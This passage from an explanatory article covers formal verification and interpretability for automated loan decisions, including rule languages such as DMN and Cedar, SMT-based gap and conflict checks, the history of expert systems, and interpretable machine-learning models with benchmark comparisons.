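| Rules with linear arithmetic over real numbers | NP-complete for conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not"; in P if all conditions must hold together | Standard result |
| ReLU networks with exact arithmetic | NP-complete | Henzinger and colleagues |
| Quantized feed-forward networks | PSPACE-hard if numbers can be very wide | Henzinger and colleagues |
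| Quantized graph networks | PSPACE-complete; NEXPTIME-complete if a step combines data from the whole graph | Chernobrovkin and colleagues |
| The same graph networks with a limit on the number of items | NP-complete | Chernobrovkin and colleagues |
| Recurrent networks | Undecidable | Bollig |
| Transformer encoders in idealized form | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer encoders with fixed precision | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard in some cases | Sälzer and colleagues |

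The transformers for which the question is undecidable are mathematical models whose precision has no fixed limit, and it stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only slowly with the length of the text. Real computers use numbers of fixed width. Limiting the input length also makes the question decidable for any computable encoder, and NP-complete if complexity is measured in terms of the limit itself. A lender that accepts employer's letters of up to 1,000 words has such a limit. Sälzer and colleagues also note that their results do not rule out checkers that sometimes fail to reach an answer.

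The proof of the PSPACE result uses numbers whose width in bits can grow exponentially with the length of the network's description. For a network fixed at 8 bits, the problem is only in NP, because an input that violates the requirement is itself a short proof of the violation. The work of Henzinger and colleagues also shows that, in practice, a checker has to examine the network that actually runs. They describe earlier work in which a tool verified an idealized version of a network, but researchers then found inputs that defeated the deployed version because it rounded its numbers. These complexity classes describe only the worst case, and Henzinger and colleagues made checking up to a thousand times faster without changing the problem's class.

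### What it costs to explain one decision

The loan applicant wants an explanation of her own case, which can be hard to compute even for a simple model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model on three explanation questions. Each model takes yes-or-no facts and returns one of two outcomes. In the lender's case, the outcomes are "approved by the software" and "not approved". The two relevant facts are whether the applicant's debt ratio is at most 35% and whether she has worked for 12 months, and the answer to both is no.

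- **Minimum change:** what is the smallest number of facts that would have to differ to change the outcome? For her it is two, since she needs both a lower ratio and a longer employment.
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of her facts that guarantees the outcome whatever the other facts are? Here one fact is enough, and either will do.
- **Counting:** if some facts are fixed, how many combinations of the others lead to approval? With 12 months of work fixed and the debt ratio left open, one of the two combinations does.

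A sufficient reason for a refusal can differ from the minimum change that would reverse it. A letter stating only that her debt ratio was above 35% would give a true and sufficient reason, but if she paid off debts in response, she would still fail the employment condition. The minimum change is more useful to someone planning to apply again.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
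|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | In P | In P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | In P | Harder than NP, on standard assumptions |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | In P | In P | As hard as proving that an NP question has the answer "no" |
| Counting | In P | As hard as counting all solutions of an NP problem | The same |

For a linear model, a program ranks the applicant's facts by how strongly they support the outcome and takes the strongest first. For a tree, it finds the minimum change by working upwards from the leaves. The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even for a tree, because the chosen facts must block every path to the opposite outcome. A program can quickly check whether a given set blocks them all, but finding the smallest such set is a covering problem with no known fast solution. This seldom matters for the small trees that programs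 learn for people to read, since 20 facts give only about a million sets to try. For a larger tree, a program can start with all the facts and drop each one in turn if the rest still suffice. The result contains no unnecessary facts, though a shorter reason may exist.

Linear models do worst at counting, but only because of large or very precise weights. Counting is fast for a scorecard that uses small whole numbers of points. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that depth makes networks harder to explain. They used parameterized complexity, which measures separately how the size of the model and the size of the change affect the computation needed. Under an assumption from that field, the minimum-change question is harder for 36-layer networks than for 6-layer ones.

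Their comparison supports the common view that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks, but it measures how hard an explanation is to compute, not whether a person would understand it. The minimum-change question counts as easy even for a tree with a million branches, which no applicant could read. They don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

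### What the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some published estimates of the computation required relied on an assumption that turned out to be false in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on *Computational Complexity*, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, explains the result. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a form of satisfiability in which every condition involves three yes-or-no variables. According to the hypothesis, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps. A stronger version, which implied the original, was a similar claim about longer conditions.

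OpenAI refuted both with an algorithm that runs in roughly 2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup> time. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than any constant multiple of *n*, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. One of the company's internal models found its core algorithm without human input. Both companies translated their results into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

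Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive minimum running times for many other problems, such as finding a group of *k* items in a graph that are all linked to one another. The derivations are still valid, but because their premise is false, they no longer give any reason to think the problems need that much time. An auditor who reads that an explanation "requires exponential time under ETH" should disregard the estimate unless it has other support. Barceló and colleagues' result about depth did not use the hypothesis, but the hypothesis had been one of the arguments for a related belief, that searching for linked groups stays slow even when *k* is small.

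The classifications in the two tables do not depend on it. NP-hardness is a proved relation between problems, and its practical significance rests on the weaker assumption that P and NP differ. The new algorithm is still far too slow to put 3-SAT in P. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), another post on the blog, gives a reason to keep believing that P and NP differ, which is that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. This is an informed opinion, not a proof. NEXPTIME-hardness does not need the assumption. Chernobrovkin and colleagues note that NEXPTIME is provably different from NP, so the hardest graph networks in the table would have no fast general checker even if P and NP were equal. The undecidability results would also still hold.

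The new algorithm will not speed up the checking of loan rules either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's method beats trying every combination. Even the faster of its two versions tries every combination when a formula has fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that large.

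## Writing decision rules and checking them by machine

The lender's three rules are English sentences that its software tries in order. Before a program can check them, somebody has to formalize them, which means translating them into logic or code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the view of Australian commentators that prescriptive rules are easy to code, while a provision that calls for judgement needs a person to decide. The lender can code a prescriptive rule such as "Refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income", but it has to send cases under a rule such as "Refuse if the loan would be irresponsible" to an officer. For the rules that can be translated, the choice of logic or programming language determines which questions a program can later answer about them.

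### Choosing a rule language

A decision table has one rule per row and one input or outcome per column. DMN, an industry standard for such tables, lets the table's author declare how to treat a case that matches several rows. *Semantic DMN* (2018) defines three of the options. Under "unique", no two rows may match the same case. Under "any", rows may overlap if they give the same outcome. Under "priority", the highest-ranked outcome among the matching rows applies.

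The lender uses yet another option, in which the first matching rule wins. *Semantic DMN* notes that the standard considers this bad practice. Rule 3 shows one reason, since nobody can tell what it covers without reading the rules above it. The lender can remove the dependence on order by spelling out the cases:

| Debt ratio | Employment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40% | Any | Refuse |
| Above 35%, up to 40% | Any | Loan officer |
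| At most 35% | Under 12 months | Loan officer |
| At most 35% | At least 12 months | Approve |

Every applicant now matches exactly one row. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016) defines two ways a table can fail. Rules overlap if a case matches several rows, which may contradict the option the table's author declared. A rule is missing if a case matches no row although the author declared that every case must match one. A checker can treat each row as a box on a graph of debt ratio against employment, then look for boxes that overlap and areas that no box covers. This is easy because each cell compares one input with fixed values, but that restriction means other software has to calculate the debt ratio first.

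Datalog suits rules about chains of relationships. A lender that treats companies under common ownership as one borrower could write that two companies belong together if one owns the other, or if both belong with a third. A Datalog program applies such rules to the known facts until nothing new follows. It always stops because it only recombines names already in the facts, a restriction that also rules out arithmetic in pure Datalog. However, no algorithm can determine for every pair of Datalog programs whether they agree on all possible facts, so the lender would have no general way to check that a rewritten version of its rules means the same.

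Answer set programs add defaults, such as "approve unless there is a reason to refuse". They handle exceptions well, but a program can have several acceptable answers or none. For example, if one rule approves every applicant who is not refused, and another refuses every applicant who is not approved, then the rules allow either decision. The author has to make sure that each case has exactly one answer.

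Catala, a language for legislation, is also built around defaults and exceptions. According to *Catala* (2021), each legal paragraph has its own matching code, so a lawyer can compare the two. The designers proved that their method of translating Catala into ordinary program code is correct, but the proof does not show that the statute is free of gaps or that the programmer understood it. Catala covers only the parts of the law that calculate something, such as the amount of a tax.

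### Permit, forbid and refuse by default

Cedar is Amazon's language for authorization, which means deciding who may do what in an application. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) wanted the language to be expressive, fast, safe and open to precise analysis, and they describe expressiveness as in tension with the other three goals.

A Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. It states who may act, which action they may take and on what, and it can add conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does. It therefore refuses by default, a forbid always beats a permit, and the order of the policies makes no difference. The lender could write Rules 1 and 2 like this:

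```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when { 100 * resource.payments > 40 * resource.income };

permit (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when { 100 * resource.payments <= 35 * resource.income
       && resource.months >= 12 };
```

For the applicant with €2,400 of income and €900 of payments, the forbid policy compares 90,000 with 96,000, and the permit policy compares 90,000 with 84,000. Neither matches, so Cedar denies the approval by default, although no rule refuses her. In access control this default is safe, because a forgotten rule blocks a user instead of admitting an intruder. But a lender that treated every denial as a refusal would reject applicants it meant to refer.

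Cedar's output can prevent this mistake. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of Cedar in which each decision comes with the policies that caused it. A denial under Rule 1 lists the forbid policy. A denial by default lists no policies, so the lender's software can send that case to an officer.

If a policy reads a field that an application lacks, the policy causes an error and Cedar ignores it. Suppose the lender adds a policy that permits approval for anyone with a guarantor, and an application with a guarantor arrives without an income figure. Cedar ignores the forbid policy because of the error, but the guarantor policy still matches, so Cedar approves the loan even though the applicant's debt ratio is unknown. Cedar's validator catches this mistake in advance if the lender supplies a schema, which lists the fields and their types. The validator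 rejects any policy that reads an optional field without first checking that the field is there.

Cedar has no general loops, so every decision ends. Most operations take constant time, and in tests on three example applications, Cutler and colleagues found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, an authorization language based on Datalog. Cedar's restrictions also exclude some useful rules. Its published grammar allows multiplication only by a constant and has no division, which is why the loan policies multiply both sides by 100 instead of computing a ratio. A policy also cannot add up a list of debts, so the lender's other software has to pass Cedar the total, and proofs about the policies do not rule out a mistake in that addition.

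### Soundness, completeness and SymCert

The restrictions allow Cedar's symbolic compiler to translate any valid set of policies into a formula for an SMT solver. This is a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once and gives an example if they can. It handles numbers, text and sets as well as yes-or-no facts.

Groups made this translation difficult. In Cedar, users can belong to teams, teams can belong to larger teams, and no team may contain itself. Encoding these rules for every possible team can make a solver run out of time or return "unknown". Cedar's compiler instead encodes them only for the finite list of people and things that the policies can reach, which keeps the question decidable.

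AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains the two guarantees that users need from such a tool. Suppose the lender asks whether its policies ever approve a loan above the 40% limit:

- **Soundness** means that if the tool answers "never", this is true of every possible applicant.
- **Completeness** means that if the tool reports a violation, at least one valid application really does break the limit.

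An unsound tool can miss a dangerous case, while a sound but incomplete tool misses none but can raise false alarms that someone has to investigate. Amazon's Zelkova, which answers a billion queries a day about an older policy language, is sound but incomplete.

For Cedar, Amazon at first had only a pencil-and-paper proof that the translation was correct for part of the language. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) is a framework that covers the full language, with proofs that Lean checks. The hardest part was turning the solver's output back into a real case. The output describes infinitely many people and things, some of them impossible, such as a course category that contains itself. SymCert keeps the solver's values for everything the policies can reach, removes all other group memberships and returns a finite example. Torlak proved that this example always violates the property being checked.

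SymCert includes five verified analyses, which check whether a set of policies refuses every request, allows every request, allows at least what another set allows, allows exactly what another set allows, or allows nothing that another set allows. Torlak logged 158 hours on the underlying models and 505 hours on the proofs. After that, the five analyses took less than an hour to write and seven hours to prove. On eight sample applications, the median question took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and the tool found likely mistakes in three of the applications.

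The proofs assume that the solver is correct, and they apply only to the Lean version, while Amazon's live service runs a version rewritten in another language, Rust. Amazon compares the two versions every day on random inputs. Disselkoen and colleagues used the same approach for the rest of Cedar. They found 4 bugs while attempting proofs and 21 more through testing, including one in an outside package for reading internet addresses. The Lean project reports that Amazon releases a new version of Cedar only when the model, proofs and tests are up to date. These checks are strong evidence that the live service matches its model, but testing cannot prove that it does so for every input.

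### Gaps, conflicts and changes in the loan rules

The lender can put similar questions about its original three outcomes directly to a solver. Let *i* be monthly income, *p* monthly debt payments and *m* months in work. If the lender removes Rule 3, some applicants get no answer, and the solver can find one from three conditions:

- *i* > 0, *p* ≥ 0 and *m* ≥ 0, so that the applicant is possible;
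- *p* ≤ 0.4*i*, so that Rule 1 does not apply;
- *p* > 0.35*i* or *m* < 12, so that Rule 2 does not apply.

The solver can satisfy the last line in two ways. If it tries *p* > 0.35*i* with an income of €2,400, payments must be above €840 and at most €960. Payments of €900 fit and the number of months can be anything, so the solver may return the applicant with 8 months in work. Another solver might return someone with no debts who started a job today, since any example proves there is a gap.

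The gap should contain only applicants above 35% and those with less than 12 months in work. To confirm this, the lender excludes both groups and asks for another example. None exists, because the conditions now contradict each other. Restoring Rule 3 closes the gap.

Now suppose the lender adds a rule that approves anyone with a guarantor. To check for a conflict, it asks the solver whether an applicant can meet the conditions of both Rule 1 and the new rule. The solver returns an example applicant with an income of €2,400, payments of €1,080 and a guarantor. The debt ratio is 45%, so Rule 1 refuses the loan and the guarantor rule approves it. The new rule also overlaps with Rule 2, but that is harmless because both approve.

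The solver cannot determine which rule should take precedence at 45%. The applicant gets the loan if the lender tries the guarantor rule first, but not if Rule 1 comes first. The guarantor rule would never apply if it came after Rule 3.

In Cedar, the forbid policy would automatically override the guarantor policy, so the lender might never notice the conflict. Amazon's tool warns about a permit policy that forbid policies cancel completely, but that warning would not appear here because the guarantor policy still applies to people at or below 40%. To find the conflict, the lender can write the condition of Rule 1 as a permit policy in a separate set, then use the check for requests in common to see whether that set and the guarantor policy ever allow the same request.

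Suppose the lender keeps Rule 1 first and puts the guarantor rule second. Before using the new version, it uses the solver to search for any applicant whose outcome differs under the old and new rules. The solver might return the applicant at 37.5%, this time with a guarantor. The old rules sent her to an officer, and the new ones approve her. The lender can then check whether the outcome changes for anyone without a guarantor, and whether the new rules approve anyone whom the old ones refused. The solver finds that neither happens for any possible applicant.

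The same check is useful when a programmer doesn't intend to change any decisions. If someone rewrites the software to round debt ratios to whole percentages, the ratio of an applicant who pays €965 out of €2,400 drops from 40.2% to 40%, so Rule 1 no longer refuses her and she goes to an officer instead. In an AWS example, developers of a photo-sharing application split one policy into three to make it easier to read. One of the new policies forbade access to private files. The tool reported that the new set was less permissive, because owners could no longer see their own private photos.

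All these checks compare rules with other rules or with a property the lender has written down. If the lender's credit policy specifies 45% but a programmer typed 40%, the rules can have no gaps or conflicts and still be wrong.

### What a rule trace leaves out

A rule trace also omits the reasons behind the rules. MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, let doctors type WHY to see the rule behind a question. When it asked whether a patient had weakened defences against infection, the first WHY displayed the rule that used the answer to work out whether the patient's immune system was suppressed. A second WHY displayed the rule that used that result to work out whether the patient was taking steroids. A third displayed rule 543, under which steroids are evidence that certain bacteria are causing a case of meningitis.

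In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited reprint of a 1983 article, Clancey reports that these rules were not enough to teach medical students, because MYCIN held no record of why they were true. One rule was against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The drug collects in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but neither fact was in the system. A doctor needs to know this reason to judge whether the risk is worth taking when no other drug would work.

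Other reasons were implicit in how the team had written the rules. Some rules applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition had no medical purpose. The team had assumed that children are not alcoholics, and the condition kept MYCIN from asking whether a child was alcoholic. MYCIN also tried rules in numerical order, which was the order the team had typed them in, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

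The lender's trace likewise shows that the applicant failed the 12-month condition, but not why the lender chose 12 months. The reason might be that newer employees default more often, that probation periods last that long, or that a competitor used the same figure. Asking the rule's author may not help, since Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

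Clancey wrote a program that linked MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual stages of an infection. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know how the organisms get from the lungs to the brain. Each step in such an explanation can itself be explained, so the author has to decide where to stop.

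Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) no longer regarded these justifications as objective proof that a rule is correct, since people can find reasons for or against almost any rule. Clancey now wanted the record to state what had been wrong with the previous version, so that later authors could improve on it. The 1993 article also gives the age limit for tetracycline as 7 instead of 8, a kind of discrepancy that readers could resolve by checking a stored source.

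### Linking each rule to its source

A practical remedy is to store each rule with the law, policy or expert advice behind it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) did this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*. They gave the state's regulations to o1, an OpenAI language model, which translated each provision into a logical rule. The system stores every rule with the number of the provision it came from. A solver then checks whether a county's explanation to an applicant is consistent with those rules.

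In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a one-person household. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. The system used an income limit of $2,082 and found the county's explanation consistent with the law. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla then changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the explanation. The solver reported a contradiction and identified provision 63-409.111, which sets the income test.

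They repeated this with 50 appeal cases, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed. The system classified about 98% of the examples correctly. It was less precise at identifying which provisions caused a contradiction. It scored 0.83 for citizenship but only 0.51 for income on a measure that combines finding the right provision with leaving out irrelevant ones, where 1 is perfect. If the correct provision was always in the list, as the study suggests, only about a third of the provisions listed for income cases were relevant.

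The test was also fairly easy, because an explanation that supports a refusal obviously contradicts an approval. Real errors are likely to be subtler, such as a county citing last year's limit. The test also did not establish that o1 had translated the regulations correctly. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla assessed the vocabulary behind the rules by plotting its terms, and found that terms for income, residency and other topics formed separate clusters. This does not show that the rules are correct, because an incorrect income rule would still use income terms.

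The San Diego case also shows that a citation can be too general. The hearing record cites provision 63-409.111 for both the ordinary income limit for one person, $1,354, and the $2,082 limit for people with a special status called modified categorical eligibility. The county relied on the lower limit, while the system checked its explanation against the higher one. The man's income exceeded both, so the result was the same. But for someone with an income of $1,800 a month, the choice of limit could have decided the case, and the provision number would not show which one the system had used. Both amounts came from a separate handbook and applied for only one year.

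A useful link must therefore identify the source of each number as well as each rule, with its dates. For the 12-month condition, the lender could record which version of the credit policy introduced it and what problem it was meant to fix. If the policy changes, a search for that version will find every rule that needs review.

### The cost of upkeep

Polit wrote in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON, which Digital Equipment used to configure customers' orders, has the best-documented maintenance history. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University delivered it in 1980 with about 750 rules, and the company's engineers needed about a year and much help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. Digital Equipment later trained people to support such systems through a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

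XCON kept growing because the company kept introducing products. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 rules a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it had become increasingly hard to change, and the company was rewriting it in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

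A lender with three rules will not have this problem, but one with hundreds of products in several countries might. Checks like Cedar's should make each rule change safer, because the lender can see whose outcome it affects before using it. The checks also need upkeep. When Amazon added dates and durations to Cedar, a developer new to Lean needed eight days to extend SymCert and its proofs. Someone still has to notice that a law or product has changed and work out the new rule.

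Language models have greatly reduced the work of drafting a rule, but it is less clear whether they have reduced the work of keeping it current. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla translated one set of regulations and did not measure the work of maintaining the translation. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a smaller trial, in which ChatGPT converted four legal statements into logic. ChatGPT once relied on a software interface that did not exist, and the author noticed three of its errors only while preparing the paper for publication. Both studies used models from 2024, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

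The missed errors matter more for maintenance than the total number of errors, because they show how easily a plausible but wrong rule can get past a reviewer. A solver would catch a draft that conflicts with existing rules, but not one that misstates the law without contradicting them. If a model had drafted every change to XCON, the maintenance team would still have had to check about 60 rules a week against their sources.

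## Learning a readable model from data and measuring its cost in accuracy

For some decisions, reviewers have no source to check a rule against. No law or policy states how likely someone with a debt ratio of 37.5% and eight months in work is to stop repaying a loan, and an experienced loan officer may judge such cases well without being able to write down how. But the lender has records of which past borrowers repaid their loans, and a program can learn a readable model from those records.

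The lender should set aside some of the records, such as the most recent year, and train the model on the rest. It should then measure the model's accuracy on the loans it set aside, because a model can fit old cases closely and still predict new ones badly. The records show outcomes only for people who got a loan. If Rule 1 has always refused applicants above 40%, nobody knows how many of them would have repaid. The lender would have to keep that limit as a written policy or test it by lending to a few applicants above it.

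### A score made of points

A points-based score adds up a few whole numbers and converts the total into a risk estimate. People wrote such scores by hand long before computers could learn them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites a 1928 score that predicted parole violations. It gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", so anyone who reads it can see that its criteria are objectionable.

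Suppose the lender's program learns this score from its old loans:

- 2 points if debt payments exceed 35% of income;
- 1 point if the applicant has worked for less than 12 months;
- default risk = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − points)), where exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power *x*.

The applicant has 3 points. Since exp(0) is 1, her risk is 1/2, or 50%. With four more months of employment she would have 2 points, and her risk would be 1/(1 + 2.718), or about 27%.

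| Her situation | Points | Default risk |
|---|---|---|
| Payments of €900, 8 months in work | 3 | 50% |
| Payments of €900, 12 months in work | 2 | 27% |
| Payments of €840, 8 months in work | 1 | 12% |
| Payments of €840, 12 months in work | 0 | 5% |

The difference between the first two rows is a counterfactual explanation, which states how a change in the facts would have changed the result. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation for credit scores. Here it is faithful, because the lender calculates it with the same score that produced the 50%. But it describes the score, not the causes of default. People who stay in a job for a year may repay more often because they work in steadier trades. If so, waiting four months would improve the applicant's score without making her more likely to repay.

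The score also works differently for her than the hand-written rules do. If the lender approves everyone with a risk below 30%, either change is enough for approval, whereas Rule 2 requires both. Adding points lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another.

Rudin describes an algorithm called RiskSLIM that learns scores of this kind. For each past loan, let *s* be the total, including the constant (−3 in the lender's score), and let *y* be 1 if the borrower defaulted and −1 if not. RiskSLIM looks for the whole numbers from −10 to 10 that minimize

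average of log(1 + exp(−*y* × *s*)) + λ × (number of facts that carry points).

The first part is small when defaulters have high totals and other borrowers have low ones. The second part adds a penalty, λ, for every fact in the score. Ten candidate facts allow 21<sup>10</sup>, or about 17 trillion, combinations of points, so the algorithm has to rule out most combinations without trying them. Rudin reports that such methods find the best score, or nearly the best, within minutes for a moderate number of facts. A quicker method is to train an ordinary logistic regression, which uses the same formula with decimal weights, and round the weights. Rounding tends to reduce accuracy. For example, three facts with weights of 0.4 would all round to zero, although together they matter.

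A reader can check whether each fact belongs in the score, whether its points have the right sign and whether the thresholds make sense. The lender can also check the percentages against the loans it set aside. If far more than 27% of the borrowers with 2 points defaulted, the formula underestimates their risk.

### Rule lists and sparse decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a program tries in order, like the lender's own three. The CORELS algorithm, which Rudin helped to develop, finds the list that minimizes

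share of past cases misclassified + λ × (number of rules).

With 10,000 old loans and a λ of 0.005, CORELS includes another rule only if it corrects at least 50 loans.

In Rudin's main example, from criminal justice, CORELS took less than a minute to produce a list of rules from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin found its error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and that requires more than 130 facts about each person. Using fewer facts also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake.

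A reader has to check the list as a whole, as with the lender's own rules. CORELS proves that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total. If the result is inaccurate, the lender knows that the conditions or the limit on length caused it, not a poor search.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds the outcome. A sparse tree has few leaves. The formula is the same as for rule lists, with a penalty for each leaf instead of each rule. Suppose the lender compares three trees on 1,000 old loans with a λ of 0.01:

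| Tree | Leaves | Loans misclassified | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio only | 2 | 120 | 0.120 + 0.02 = 0.140 |
| Debt ratio, then employment | 3 | 105 | 0.105 + 0.03 = 0.135 |
| Four further questions about other facts added or substituted | 6 | 95 | 0.095 + 0.06 = 0.155 |

The second tree has the lowest total. With a λ of 0.001, the totals would be 0.122, 0.108 and 0.101, and the largest tree would have the lowest. Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a smaller tree, and the lender should record who made that decision and why.

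Older algorithms such as CART, from 1984, pick the best question at each step without revising earlier ones. Rudin warns that this can produce 200 conditions where five would do. A newer algorithm, GOSDT, searches for the tree with the lowest total of errors plus a penalty for size, and skips whole groups of trees once it has proved that none of them can be the best. It works only with yes-or-no facts, so somebody has to propose thresholds such as 35% first. The search also takes time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

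Every applicant reaches exactly one leaf, so a tree cannot have the gaps and overlaps that a hand-written decision table can. The lender can turn each path into a row of a decision table and use a solver to check, for example, whether any path approves someone above 40%.

### Generalized additive models

Thresholds treat a debt ratio of 35.1% very differently from one of 35%. A generalized additive model can replace each threshold with a curve:

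log(risk / (1 − risk)) = *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(debt ratio) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(months in work) + …

The constant *b* sets the starting level, and each function *f* converts one fact into an amount that raises or lowers the risk. The lender's score is a simple case in which *b* is −3 and each function has a single step.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that a program builds in many small steps. All the curves start flat. The program takes one fact, fits a small tree that predicts the remaining errors from that fact alone, and adds a fraction of the result to the fact's curve. It then moves to the next fact, and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times. It can also add a few terms for pairs of facts, for example when a debt ratio matters more for people in new jobs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes InterpretML, the open-source package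 that provides EBMs, as a tool for auditors as well as data scientists. Amsterdam used an EBM in its trial of a model for welfare applications.

For any applicant, the lender can list how much each curve contributed, and the contributions add up exactly to the result. LIME and SHAP produce similar lists for opaque models, but only as post-hoc explanations. A reader can also inspect each curve for implausible shapes. If the risk fell steadily with time in work but jumped at 11 months, the lender might find that one employer's 11-month contracts caused the jump, and remove the jump from the curve. However, a model with 20 curves and ten pairs is much harder to understand than a score based on two facts. A clerk could not apply it from memory, though people can check it piece by piece with a computer.

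### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be opaque to be as accurate as possible. She argues that on structured data with meaningful features, such as tables of income, debts and employment, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once the data is properly prepared. She also points out that no data was used to draw the widely copied chart from DARPA's explainable AI programme that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain.

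Rudin's evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. Different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on the same data. The team made larger gains by reading its models and correcting the data errors it noticed. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team entered an additive model instead. According to Rudin, a co-author of that model, it performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize. Both cases are counterexamples to the supposed rule, but they come from a researcher who specializes in readable models, so they are not a representative sample.

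Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, is the set of all models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. If the best model misclassifies 10% of the training loans and the margin is one percentage point, every model with an error of up to 11% belongs to the set. The argument has four steps:

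1. Loan outcomes are partly random. Two borrowers with identical figures may end differently because one of them falls ill, so many different models fit the records almost equally well.
2. If the set is large, it contains whole neighbourhoods, each consisting of one complicated model and everything that differs from it only slightly.
3. Suppose that every complicated model has some simple model close to it.
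4. Each neighbourhood that is wide enough then contains a simple model, and this model is nearly as accurate as the best.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this holds. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that the set contains at least as many simple models as there are separate neighbourhoods that fit inside it.

The argument depends heavily on step 3. A short score can't closely approximate a model in which the effect of each fact depends on five others. Step 1 can fail too, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concedes that the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise. The theory also doesn't provide a way to find the simple model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running many algorithms first to judge whether the search is worthwhile. If very different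 methods perform about equally well, the set is probably large.

A large set has a drawback for the applicant because models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about individuals. One score might put her risk at 50% and another at 27%. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, since experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* adds that they can choose a fairer one. But the applicant could reasonably ask why the lender chose the score that counted against her, and to answer her, the lender needs a record of the alternatives it considered.

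### What the benchmarks show

Most recent comparisons report the AUC. For loans, this is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 types of model, including the EBM, on 51 datasets. The table gives the AUC for a plain linear model, the EBM and whichever single type of model did best.

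| Dataset | Linear | EBM | Best | EBM's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.002 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.004 |
| German consumer credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.009 |
| Diabetes | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.004 |
| Whether drivers accept a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.045 |

On the first two credit datasets, the EBM eliminated about 90% of the linear model's shortfall. On the German dataset, which has only 1,000 loans, the EBM's shortfall is smaller than the variation between test runs. The coupon data is a clear exception, probably because whether a driver accepts a coupon depends on combinations of destination, time and coupon type, which separate curves cannot represent.

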